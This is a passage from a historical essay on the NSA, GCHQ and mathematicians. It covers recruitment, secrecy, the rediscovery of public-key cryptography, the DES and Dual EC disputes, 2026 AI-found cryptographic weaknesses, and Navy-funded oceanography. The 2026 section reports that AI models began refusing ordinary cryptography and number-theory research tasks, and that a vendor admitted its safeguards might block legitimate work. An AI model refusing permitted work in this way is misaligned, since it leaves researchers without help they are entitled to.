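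The career of Mary Lynn Reed, the NSA's chief of mathematics research in 2018, shows how easily people can move in and out of the agency. *Mary Lynn Reed leads mathematicians at the National Security Agency* (Peterson, 2018) reports that Reed finished a doctorate in algebraic geometry in 1995, when mathematicians from Eastern Europe had flooded the American job market. Reed took a teaching post at a college of pharmacy, and a year later accepted an NSA job without knowing what the work would be. Several years later, Reed left for a software company in San Diego but kept a top-secret clearance at an NSA manager's request. Two days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Reed was doing counterterrorism work at a research center in nearby La Jolla.

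That center belongs to IDA, the nonprofit whose consultants worked on laser weapons. IDA runs three centers for the NSA, in La Jolla, in Princeton and in Bowie, Maryland, near the agency's headquarters. Most of their researchers have doctorates, according to IDA's *Center for Communications and Computing*. IDA tries to make the centers feel like university departments. *Institute for Defense Analyses*, a history by the operations researchers' association INFORMS, describes afternoon tea, champagne when someone solved a major problem, and summer workshops with prominent visiting mathematicians. IDA opened the La Jolla center in 1989 partly to attract people who did not want to leave the West Coast.

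### The Princeton center and the protests

IDA's code-breaking division began on a campus. Princeton University put up a building for it, von Neumann Hall, in 1960, according to Lange's *An Open and Shut Argument* in the university's alumni magazine. Many of the division's mathematicians were professors working on contract. Adrian Albert, a well-known algebraist at the University of Chicago, became its director in 1961, and Richard Leibler took over a year later. By 1964, twelve universities helped oversee IDA as a whole.

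In 1968 Vietnam War protesters at Princeton and Columbia targeted IDA, and the universities gave up their part in running it. But the division stayed in von Neumann Hall because it had a lease. In 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia, Princeton's administrators barely prevented a clash between students and police outside the building. IDA then used an option to extend the lease by five years. INFORMS adds that the division's staff threatened to break away from IDA and make their own contract with the Pentagon unless the university covered the costs of the demonstrations. The division moved two miles up the road in 1975, and the center remains there.

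Princeton does not allow classified research on campus, but it lets professors spend one day a week during term on outside work. Some of them use the day for classified consulting. They tell the university how many days they spent and where, but not what they did. A professor can therefore spend up to a fifth of the working week on secret research and still appear in every count as a full-time academic.

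### What those who return may say

Mathematicians who return from the NSA may discuss anything in the open literature, but not the classified problems they worked on or the methods they used. Former employees must also submit writing related to their old work for prepublication review. Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, joked to Bohannon that colleagues who return "seem to get amnesia about what they were working on".

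Researchers may be discreet even about work that is not secret. Keith Devlin of Stanford worked from 2002 to 2006 on an unclassified Defense Department project about finding useful intelligence in huge amounts of data. He had no clearance and could publish results, but the researchers were asked not to make public statements about the project. Devlin complied until 2014.

Some general ideas did get out. In 1951 Leibler and Solomon Kullback, who both worked on codes for the government, published a way of measuring how far one probability distribution differs from another. This measure, now called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard tool in statistics and machine learning. INFORMS suggests it may resemble secret methods Leibler developed for Venona, a project to read Soviet spies' messages. The Soviet code was unbreakable if its users never reused a key, but statistical analysis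 showed that they sometimes had. If INFORMS is right, mathematicians outside the government got the tool without learning about one of its best uses.

### How large was the drain?

Rankin's figure allows an estimate. American universities awarded roughly 1,800 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics in the early 2010s. If everyone the NSA hired had just finished one, its share would have been:

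- 30 ÷ 1,800 = 1.7 percent at the low end
- 40 ÷ 1,800 = 2.2 percent at the high end

The agency hires only US citizens, who earned about 850 of these doctorates, a little under half. Dividing by 850 instead gives 3.5 to 4.7 percent of the people it could have hired.

Both results may be too high, because some of the 30 to 40 probably had only a bachelor's or master's degree and would never have become university researchers. Even those with doctorates might not have become researchers. Reed joined the NSA instead of teaching at a pharmacy college, so university research may have lost very little.

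Other omissions make the estimate too low. It probably leaves out the people IDA hires, and it certainly leaves out part-time work. One mathematician, speaking anonymously, told Bohannon of setting aside university research several times after 2001 to work for the agency. Nobody outside the agency knows how much part-time work professors do for it, but if 100 of them each gave it three months a year, universities would lose 25 working years annually, nearly as much as they lose to one year's new hires in the first year.

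The average can also understate the loss in subjects of particular interest to the NSA, such as number theory, algebra and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). If all its recruits came from fields that produced a fifth of the doctorates, the agency would be taking 8 to 11 percent of the new doctorates in those fields. It may also take the best of them. Jim Simons worked at IDA's Princeton division from 1964 to 1968, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth from 1968 to 1969. Both left for universities, Simons to head a mathematics department and Knuth to go to Stanford, so such losses can be temporary.

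On these figures, the NSA was probably hiring a few percent of new American mathematicians in the early 2010s, a noticeable loss but far too few to empty a field. Rankin's estimate dates from more than 20 years after the Cold War, so we can't use it to tell how many the agency hired in the 1960s.

Britain has tried to limit the loss to open research by splitting mathematicians' time. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart to the NSA, also hires many mathematicians, and in 2005 it set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research with the University of Bristol. Heilbronn's research fellows spend half their time on work for GCHQ, much of it secret, and half on their own publishable research. Whether universities gain depends on what the fellows would otherwise have done. If ten fellows would have gone into banking, open research gains five working years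 a year, but if they would have held ordinary academic posts, it loses five. Compared with full-time agency staff, fellows can keep publishing and return to an academic career more easily.

### Military money and abstract mathematics

Mathematics in American universities became more abstract after the Second World War, though it should have become more practical if patrons steer a field toward work they can use. The historian Alma Steingart tries to explain why in *Conditional Inequalities* (2013), her doctoral thesis on pure mathematics, which people pursue for its own sake, and applied mathematics, which they develop for problems outside mathematics.

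The military preferred applied work. Mina Rees, who ran the mathematics branch of the Office of Naval Research, wrote in 1948 that over four-fifths of its mathematics spending went to applied mathematics, statistics, numerical analysis and computing devices. The National Science Foundation also favored applied fields at first. In 1952 Albert calculated that they received 77 percent of its mathematics budget. Another 17 percent went to analysis, the branch that grew out of calculus, leaving 6 percent for the rest of pure mathematics.

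Yet applied mathematicians remained a minority in American universities through the 1950s. They had little trouble getting money, but complained that their colleagues did not respect them. The leading journals rarely printed their papers, and conferences put them in separate sessions. Steingart sees military support as part of the problem. The field could not have grown without it, but it made applied mathematics look like work done to order, which set the field apart from the rest of academic mathematics.

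Pure mathematicians could go their own way because their work cost little. They also learned to describe it as "basic research", the government's term for work that might one day be useful, although nobody could yet say how. In 1954 a committee surveying applied mathematics circulated a draft report that called applied mathematics "secular" and pure mathematics "monastic". Marston Morse, a leading pure mathematician, objected that the terms would not mislead mathematicians but might mislead members of the National Science Foundation's board, who were unlikely to fund research that sounded cut off from the world. The published report dropped the comparison. The foundation's research grants in mathematics rose from $104,500 in 1953 to $562,400 in 1955, with a growing share for pure mathematics.

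This fits poorly with Forman's view that military money turned physicists toward their patrons' needs. In mathematics, the money went toward applied work, but most university researchers moved toward abstraction. The money did help build new fields, including game theory and much of computing, but these grew alongside pure mathematics and did not replace it. Mathematicians in France, who had no such patron, were also turning to abstraction, so the trend probably did not depend on American funding.

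Sometimes the same military contract supported both applied and theoretical work. In 1948 Kurt Friedrichs of New York University published a paper with Hans Lewy on how a dock affects the waves around it, and another paper on whether a class of equations has solutions and whether those solutions are unique. A footnote in the second, more theoretical paper mentioned a Navy contract on the flow of gases.

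### What the NSA's grants paid for

Unlike the Navy in the 1940s, the NSA put most of its open grants into fields that pure mathematicians already liked. In 1987 it started a grants program for algebra, number theory, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics. According to NSA's *Mathematical Sciences Program*, the agency does not accept proposals on cryptography because it does not want to appear to endorse particular approaches to the subject.

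Bohannon put the program's 2015 budget at $4 million, about 1 percent of the more than $400 million a year that mathematicians received from other federal agencies. But the NSA spent the money on only a few subjects. David Vogan, then president of the AMS, said that for number theory and probability, "it's not a trivial amount of money".

Bohannon also searched Google Scholar for papers whose authors thanked the NSA for support. The number grew during and after the Cold War, fell between 1999 and 2002, then rose steeply, passing 500 in 2013. These counts overstate the agency's importance. Scientific American reports that the program offered about $3.3 million in research grants that year, or less than $7,000 per paper. That is too little to pay for most research, so many authors must have had other support. The search also covered every discipline, and the NSA funded work in physics and computer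 security as well as mathematics.

The NSA's grants may have kept a few people in number theory who would otherwise have left, but there is little sign that they changed what the field studied. Jobs could have had more influence, since a student choosing between two branches of mathematics might prefer the one with a large employer. These figures are not enough to test that.

### The argument after Snowden

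In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records and e-mails on a huge scale. The documents also strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a public encryption standard. Hales told Bohannon that before the leaks, mathematicians knew colleagues who had worked for the agency and hardly anyone cared.

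Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago called on the AMS to cut its ties with the NSA. Beilinson, who grew up in the Soviet Union, said that the spying made the United States look like "a bloated version" of that country. Hales wrote an article explaining the mathematics of the weakened standard and concluded that the flaw was deliberate. Vogan compared the tampering to falsifying medical research for profit, because it would permanently damage the standing of science.

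Richard George, who had worked at the NSA for 41 years, defended the agency in the society's journal. He wrote that colleagues there "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights" and that nobody had ever proved the agency responsible for a weakness in an encryption method. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, also wrote in its defense. *More on the AMS and NSA* (2015) records that the security experts Matthew Green, Ethan Heilman and Bruce Schneier replied in a letter titled "Misleading mathematicians". The critics had a strong point, since Wertheimer had never denied that the NSA created a back door.

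Secrecy made a proper debate difficult. Harris and Jackson had trouble finding authors who would defend the agency, and they suspected this was partly because the law limited what some potential authors could say in public. So the mathematicians who knew most about the NSA's work were the least able to discuss it, much as Berkner had feared in 1954.

Critics disagreed about whether to cut ties with the NSA. Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota, who had never held a clearance, called the deliberate weakening of security standards inexcusable. But he thought the country needed the NSA and the NSA needed mathematicians, and he did not discourage students from applying there. Devlin felt betrayed and urged other mathematicians to refuse to work with American intelligence agencies.

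The AMS kept its ties to the NSA, the main one being the panels it had organized since the early 1990s to judge grant proposals. In 2014 the society's leaders defended this on the grounds that the grants excluded cryptology and classified research, and said they believed most members supported the program. Vogan later urged them to reconsider, but told Bohannon that a meeting on the subject had been "terrible" and that the other leaders had shown little interest even in making a public statement. Vogan thought most ordinary members felt the same way. Korman and Tong (2016), in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians*, called the profession's response "largely uninvolved".

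Self-interest was probably one reason. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, who refuses NSA money, said that most fellow researchers "have never met a funding source they do not like". But the agency supplied about 1 percent of federal money for mathematics, so few members can have depended on it. Distance from the agency's work may matter as much. The academics who were most uneasy worked on computer security and used the standards that the agency had tampered with, while a number theorist with an NSA grant could publish freely and never see how the agency used mathematics. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA* (2015) that keeping the ties was as much a political position as ending them.

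Budget cuts weakened the NSA's ties to academic mathematicians more than the protest had. By 2024 the agency had stopped making new research grants to individual mathematicians, citing "continuing budgetary reasons", and funded only activities such as conferences and undergraduate research. NSA mathematicians judge the proposals for this funding, according to the agency's *Proposal Submission Guidelines*. The agency also still offers mathematicians sabbaticals and jobs.

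## Cryptography: a subject universities had to rediscover

The NSA hired mathematicians from a large university field, but cryptography barely existed as a university subject. Until the mid-1970s, governments employed nearly everyone who worked seriously on codes and kept their results secret. Academic researchers then worked out some of the most important results independently, and the NSA spent years trying to limit what they published.

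### A state monopoly

Governments had kept their work on codes secret for centuries. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) traces the practice to the Renaissance, when European states set up permanent offices to open and read letters. Venice threatened to execute cryptologists who betrayed its secrets. US laws of 1933 and 1950 punished such disclosures with fines and prison terms. Secrecy mattered because a country that learns someone is reading its messages will change its codes. Britain and the United States hid their wartime success against German ciphers for almost 30 years.

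Cost also kept outsiders away. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a secret history that the NSA later declassified, explains that serious cryptography took resources only governments could muster. Businesses sometimes encoded their own messages, but according to Kahn they almost never tried to break a competitor's code. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, one of the few outsiders to make a major contribution, published a mathematical theory of secret communication in 1949.

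*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that even in 1982, several years after academics had taken up the subject, the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. So universities had never had a large body of cryptographers to lose to secret work, because the state kept the methods and results from anyone without a clearance.

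### How two strangers can agree on a secret key

Traditional codes require the sender and recipient to share a key in advance. The key is a secret number that controls how they scramble and unscramble messages. Armies had to deliver fresh keys to every unit, and two strangers on a computer network could not write to each other secretly. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. One form lets two people agree on a key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send.

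Suppose Anna and Ben have never met. They openly agree on two numbers, 2 and 19. After each calculation, they will divide the result by 19 and keep only the remainder.

1. Anna secretly picks the number 5 and raises 2 to the 5th power, which gives 32. Dividing by 19 leaves 13, and Anna sends 13 to Ben.
2. Ben secretly picks 7 and raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128. Dividing by 19 leaves 14, and Ben sends 14 to Anna.
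3. Anna raises Ben's 14 to the 5th power, which gives 537,824. The remainder is 10.
4. Ben raises Anna's 13 to the 7th power, which gives 62,748,517. The remainder is also 10.

Anna and Ben now share the number 10, which neither of them sent. They get the same answer because both have in effect raised 2 to the power of 5 × 7, or 35. They can use the shared number as the key to an ordinary code.

The eavesdropper has seen 2, 19, 13 and 14, and has to find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 19. This is easy with such small numbers, since the remainders run 2, 4, 8, 16, 13 and the fifth one matches. But if Anna and Ben replace 19 with a suitable prime number hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the secret power in a practical time, while their calculations still take a fraction of a second. Mathematicians call the task of finding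 the power the discrete logarithm problem.

Another form of public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other secret to unscramble it. In the best-known version, the recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Senders use the product to scramble their messages, but unscrambling them requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

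### The secret discovery

British government cryptographers found both methods first. James Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's communications security branch, describes the work in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage huge numbers of keys, but Ellis, like everyone else, assumed that secret communication was impossible without them.

Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. It described a system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line so that an eavesdropper could not make out the speaker. The receiver knew exactly what the noise was and could subtract it. The two people did not need to share a secret beforehand because the receiver took part in the scrambling.

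Ellis wondered whether written messages could work in the same way, and one night in bed he found a proof that they could. His internal report of January 1970 described three gigantic look-up tables that anyone could own. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up the message together with that result in the second table, and sends back the entry. The recipient looks up that entry together with the secret number in the third table to recover the message. If the tables are big and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards. Nobody could build such tables, so the proof showed only that the idea was possible in principle.

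Ellis considered his own number theory weak and left the practical methods to others. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks described the method based on multiplying primes. Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different scheme in January 1974. He later thought of the simpler exchange that Anna and Ben used, but did not write it up until August 1976. GCHQ called these methods "non-secret encryption" and did not make them public.

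### The open discovery

At Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were working on the same problem without access to classified research. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that by the mid-1970s he could see computers and communications merging, which meant that people outside government would need cryptography. While a student at Berkeley, Ralph Merkle had independently thought of a slower way to agree on a key in public, and he later joined Hellman's group.

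In June 1976 Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a computer conference, but they had no practical method yet. The NSA historian Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Ellis wrote a classified paper in July saying they had little idea how to find one. Diffie and Hellman found one within about a month. Their paper *New Directions in Cryptography*, published in November, contained the key exchange that Williamson had devised. It also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message and whether someone has altered it.

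Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT rediscovered the prime-number method in April 1977, and it became known as RSA, after their initials. After *Scientific American* described it that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the technical report. Andrew Arenth of the NSA had already concluded in an October 1976 memo that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

### What secrecy cost

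Secrecy made researchers do the same work twice, but it delayed public discovery of the methods only briefly. The MIT researchers described RSA less than three and a half years after Cocks. The key exchange appeared in public within about three years of Williamson's first paper, and only three months after he wrote a report on the method.

GCHQ seems to have made little use of its head start. Ellis deliberately left applications out of his account, so outsiders can't be certain, but he describes inventions, not working systems. The open researchers went further in some respects. Ellis does not mention digital signatures, which are now essential for checking websites and software updates. He acknowledges that GCHQ had not anticipated another public-key method, which Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977. That method turned out to be weak, and Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. Researchers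 in an open field could find such mistakes because anyone was free to look for them.

The inventors at GCHQ could not take credit for their work. By 1982 Diffie had heard rumors about them and persuaded Ellis to meet him. At a pub in Cheltenham, Diffie suddenly asked Ellis how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it. GCHQ did not tell the public about its invention until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

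The short delay in this case may not be typical. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking codes, stayed out of the open literature for much longer. It compares how a code scrambles pairs of messages that differ slightly, and uses the pattern to work out the key. Researchers at IBM knew of it by 1974 and kept it quiet after consulting the NSA. It became public only around 1990, when Eli Biham and Shamir published it. Academics who designed codes in the meantime did not know of the attack, so they could not protect against it. Other secret discoveries may still be unknown outside the agencies, so the known cases could understate how long secrecy usually lasts.

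### Threats, patents and grants

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's papers. Meyer warned that publishing research on codes might violate arms export law, which treated some cryptography as a munition. The letter gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* found that Meyer worked for the NSA.

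Hellman and two students, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that they could legally publish, but he could not rule out a prosecution. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz promised that the university would defend them, but added that if they lost, "we can't go to jail for you". He also advised against letting the students speak, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

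A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on personal initiative, so the letter is weak evidence of NSA policy. But researchers had no easy way to avoid trouble. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to stay away from, and its staff would not say.

The government did use its legal powers against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. In October 1977 the university applied for a patent on an encryption device Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device to scramble telephone calls. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers'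 order in October.

The NSA also tried to influence which research received grants. In 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation, which agreed to send them proposals on cryptography for review. The foundation kept the final decision for itself and said it would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons. The reviews gave the agency early warning of new research, but it still approved the Rivest proposal whose funding led to RSA. The proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs.

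In 1980 the NSA objected to new grant proposals that Adleman and Rivest had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), because it thought that publishing the likely results would harm national security. It suggested that both ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman protested because he feared the work would end up classified. The NSF funded him that December, on condition that he show it any results that might need classification before publishing them and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same condition for Rivest, who received a grant in September 1981 after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

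### A failed law and a voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the summer of 1977. At first he did not understand why academics cared so much about codes, because the main buyers he knew of were governments and drug dealers. He went to California to ask them, and they explained that businesses would need to protect their computers.

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, ask Congress for a law, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law for cryptographic research similar to the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and President Carter's administration wanted to protect academic freedom. The NSA's own history called the bill "dead on arrival".

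The remaining option was voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group considered compulsory prepublication review but rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had neither requested nor received special security clearances for the task.

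Instead, the group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

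Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. In his minority report, he argued that nobody could clearly separate basic research from knowledge useful for real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be a first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the solution. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so many authors must have taken part. But submission was voluntary, so the agency may have had concerns about other papers that it never saw in advance. Wallerstein reports that it most feared a "blockbuster" paper slipping through.

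Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Most cryptographers knew each other, few of their papers caused problems, and the NSA had experts who could judge them. The system lasted about a decade, then "fell apart", in Inman's words, because the number of uses for cryptography grew so quickly.

### The NSA's reasons, and Inman's second thoughts

The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. It also feared that researchers might reveal ideas that helped others break American codes. Governments replace code machines slowly, so a discovery that made one unsafe could cause trouble for decades. In 1982 the United States still used some machines that dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

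In 1979, NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned in the agency's technical journal that the NSA would gradually lose its technical advantage as outsiders discovered ideas "known (as we suppose) only to us".

Hellman agreed that secrecy about codes had been very useful in the Second World War. But he argued that computers had created new dangers, including economic crime and possibly even police-state surveillance, and that weak commercial codes themselves threatened national security. On this view, cryptography research could both hinder the NSA's eavesdropping and protect Americans. The agency was responsible for both jobs but gave more weight to the harm to its eavesdropping.

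Inman later came close to agreeing with Hellman. In 2014 he told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA had lost less foreign intelligence than it feared. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, Inman said he would now care more about how quickly researchers could make strong codes available. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs as an example of the damage poor security outside government could do.

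Hellman had second thoughts too. He still believed that he would have done most of the same things, but admitted that during the dispute he had followed his ego instead of asking what was right. Inman's evidence is also limited, because outsiders cannot check what intelligence the NSA lost. But Bomgardner writes that "the cryptologic world did not end", and the agency has accepted the outcome. It inducted Diffie into its Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

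### The turn to funding and standards

After the NSA failed to stop publication, it relied more on influencing who received grants and which codes people used. Inman got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The NSA also started its own unclassified grant program, which made its first award in fiscal year 1982. The effect on the field is hard to measure because funding agencies often don't explain why they reject a proposal.

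Standards gave the agency more direct influence. Companies want their computers to work together, so most use whatever codes are recommended by the government's standards body, then the National Bureau of Standards and now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A researcher can publish a better code, but few people will use it if it is not in the standard.

The first dispute concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a code from the 1970s that banks and other businesses used widely. IBM had designed it with keys of 64 bits, or binary digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. The NSA wanted to cut the key to 48 bits, and the two sides compromised on 56. This left about 72 quadrillion keys, 1/256 as many as IBM's design allowed.

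Diffie and Hellman campaigned for a longer key and lost. In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Declassified documents later showed that the agency had pushed for the shorter key. Inman has since explained that the aim was a code strong enough to protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to break it. That protection had failed by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. But DES had also been designed to resist differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that the NSA knew about and academics did not, so users could not tell how strong the code was apart from its short key.

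Dual EC, the standard that mathematicians accused the NSA of tampering with after the Snowden leaks, is harder to defend. It generates the random numbers that computers use to make keys, and NIST approved it in 2006. It depends on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points mathematicians can add much like numbers. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number who saw a short stretch of the generator's output could predict everything that followed, including future keys.

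Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone had the secret number. Researchers outside government exposed Dual EC's suspicious design within about a year, but they could not make NIST withdraw it. The standard stayed in place for another six years, and NIST advised people to stop using it only after the 2013 leaks.

### The weaknesses AI companies found in 2026

AI has brought back the argument over whether to publish discoveries about codes. On December 5, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each company's researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no affected codes and are withholding their methods.

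The statement said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their systems to these standards by mid-2027.

Outsiders have had to guess which codes are weak, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which codes the NSA had warned about and inferred that the problem might be an attack on common elliptic-curve codes. A source Bruce Schneier considered reliable had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. Such an attack would matter a great deal because many websites use an elliptic-curve version of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Neither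 company has confirmed it.

Companies had been more open earlier in the year. Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic published in July, both found by its Claude Mythos model. One was on a proposed signature method called HAWK, and the other was on a weakened version of the common code AES. In November, academic cryptographers discussed another Anthropic result at a closed meeting at MIT, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Anthropic also published that result, an attack on some post-quantum methods that would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can build. None of these published attacks threatened a system in use, and Anthropic withheld other attacks that might.

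The NSA was already trying to control the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency had been talking privately to AI companies since the summer and had asked them to pause work on breaking codes. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. Anthropic paused in October and Google in November, and OpenAI also paused, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and a rule giving it the first look at any important findings. In response to such reports, the agency denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

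Most academic cryptographers said little about the secret findings at first. Soghoian believes that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Those who did speak mostly opposed limits on research. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted that companies should sometimes delay publishing an attack to give others time to protect themselves. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) objected to slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that survive attempts to break them, and adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

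The discoveries at GCHQ and Stanford support the view that others will find the same mathematics. GCHQ's secrecy made nobody outside safer, because it hid a way of protecting messages. But Anthropic and OpenAI are hiding ways of attacking systems that people still use, so even a short delay could help if owners use the time to replace those systems. That is an argument for withholding an attack for a while, but not for stopping academics from looking for other attacks.

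Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, worried most about academics losing access to AI models. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), he argued that restrictions on these models could let the NSA suppress independent research in cryptography, as it had tried to do at various times over the past half-century. Some colleagues had already told him that models were refusing ordinary research tasks they would have helped with weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic banned all its customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used codes. The company admitted that its safeguards might also block some legitimate work, including the design of new codes and research in number theory.

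Anthropic expected the change to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models. It is hard to judge the effect on cryptographers from that figure, because they make up a tiny share of users. If they lose access, Grubbs expects some to move to Europe and others to join AI companies, where they would do research that is in effect classified. It is too early to know whether he is right, but the NSA would find it easier to limit this kind of research than it did in the 1970s. Diffie and Hellman could develop their ideas without anyone's permission, while a cryptographer who relies on the best AI models needs the cooperation of a few companies, and the NSA has already persuaded several of those companies to pause their own work.

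## Oceanography: the Navy's questions and its restricted data

Oceanographers need ships, whereas Diffie and Hellman could work on codes with little more than paper and a computer. After the Second World War, the Navy paid most of the cost of running research ships. Its funding influenced what oceanographers studied, and the Navy kept the most detailed measurements of the sea floor secret. Historians and geologists still disagree about whether this secrecy delayed plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates.

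The main account of the period is *Science on a Mission* (2021) by Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science who trained as a geologist. She concentrated on Scripps in California, Woods Hole in Massachusetts and the Lamont observatory at Columbia University.

### Why the Navy paid for ocean science

Light and radar do not travel far in seawater, so navies hunt submarines with sound. The speed of sound in the sea depends on temperature, saltiness and pressure, and a sound wave bends toward water in which it travels more slowly. At the thermocline, a layer below the warm surface water where the temperature drops quickly with depth, a sonar beam bends downward and hardly reaches the water farther ahead, where a submarine can hide. These conditions change during the day and with the seasons. The Navy therefore constantly needed new measurements, as Jouvenet (2022) explains in *L’océan sous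 surveillance*, a review of Oreskes's book.

Before the war, American oceanographers could not have provided this. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, they had little money and worked mostly in shallow coastal waters, while Norwegians, Britons and Germans led the field. During the war, a sonar laboratory in San Diego grew to 600 people. *MPL Seeking Signals*, a history of the Scripps laboratory that followed it, reports that they learned, among other things, that shrimp and fish make much of the sea's background noise, and that a layer that rises and sinks every day reflects sound as if it were the bottom.

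After the war, the Office of Naval Research supported oceanography at Scripps and Woods Hole and at new centers including Lamont, Texas A&M and the University of Miami, according to the National Academies' *50 Years of Ocean Discovery* (2000). So the field gained researchers, with little of the drain seen in mathematics.

In the later part of the Cold War, the Office of Naval Research shared the funding of American oceanography with the National Science Foundation. Issues in Science and Technology calls the office the field's sole patron for several decades, which is too strong at least for that period. In 1978 the office provided $5.9 million, or 24.8 percent, of Woods Hole's budget, and the foundation provided $10.1 million, or 42.6 percent, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *2 agencies bear brunt of WHOI budget* (1978). At Scripps in 1985, the Navy paid for about a quarter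 of research and the foundation for about a third, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Without Much of a Splash, Navy Backing Sea Research*. Oceanography depended much more on the office in the 1950s. Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, told the foundation in 1959 that the office had paid most of the cost of running ships since the war, apart from applied projects.

### The thermocline and the deep ocean

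Navy money could lead scientists to basic questions as well as away from them. The thermocline, the sharp drop in temperature beneath the ocean's warm surface layer, was a practical problem for sonar operators, but it was also a scientific puzzle. The sun warms the surface, and mixing carries some of the heat down. If nothing opposed this, the warm layer would slowly thicken and the thermocline would fade.

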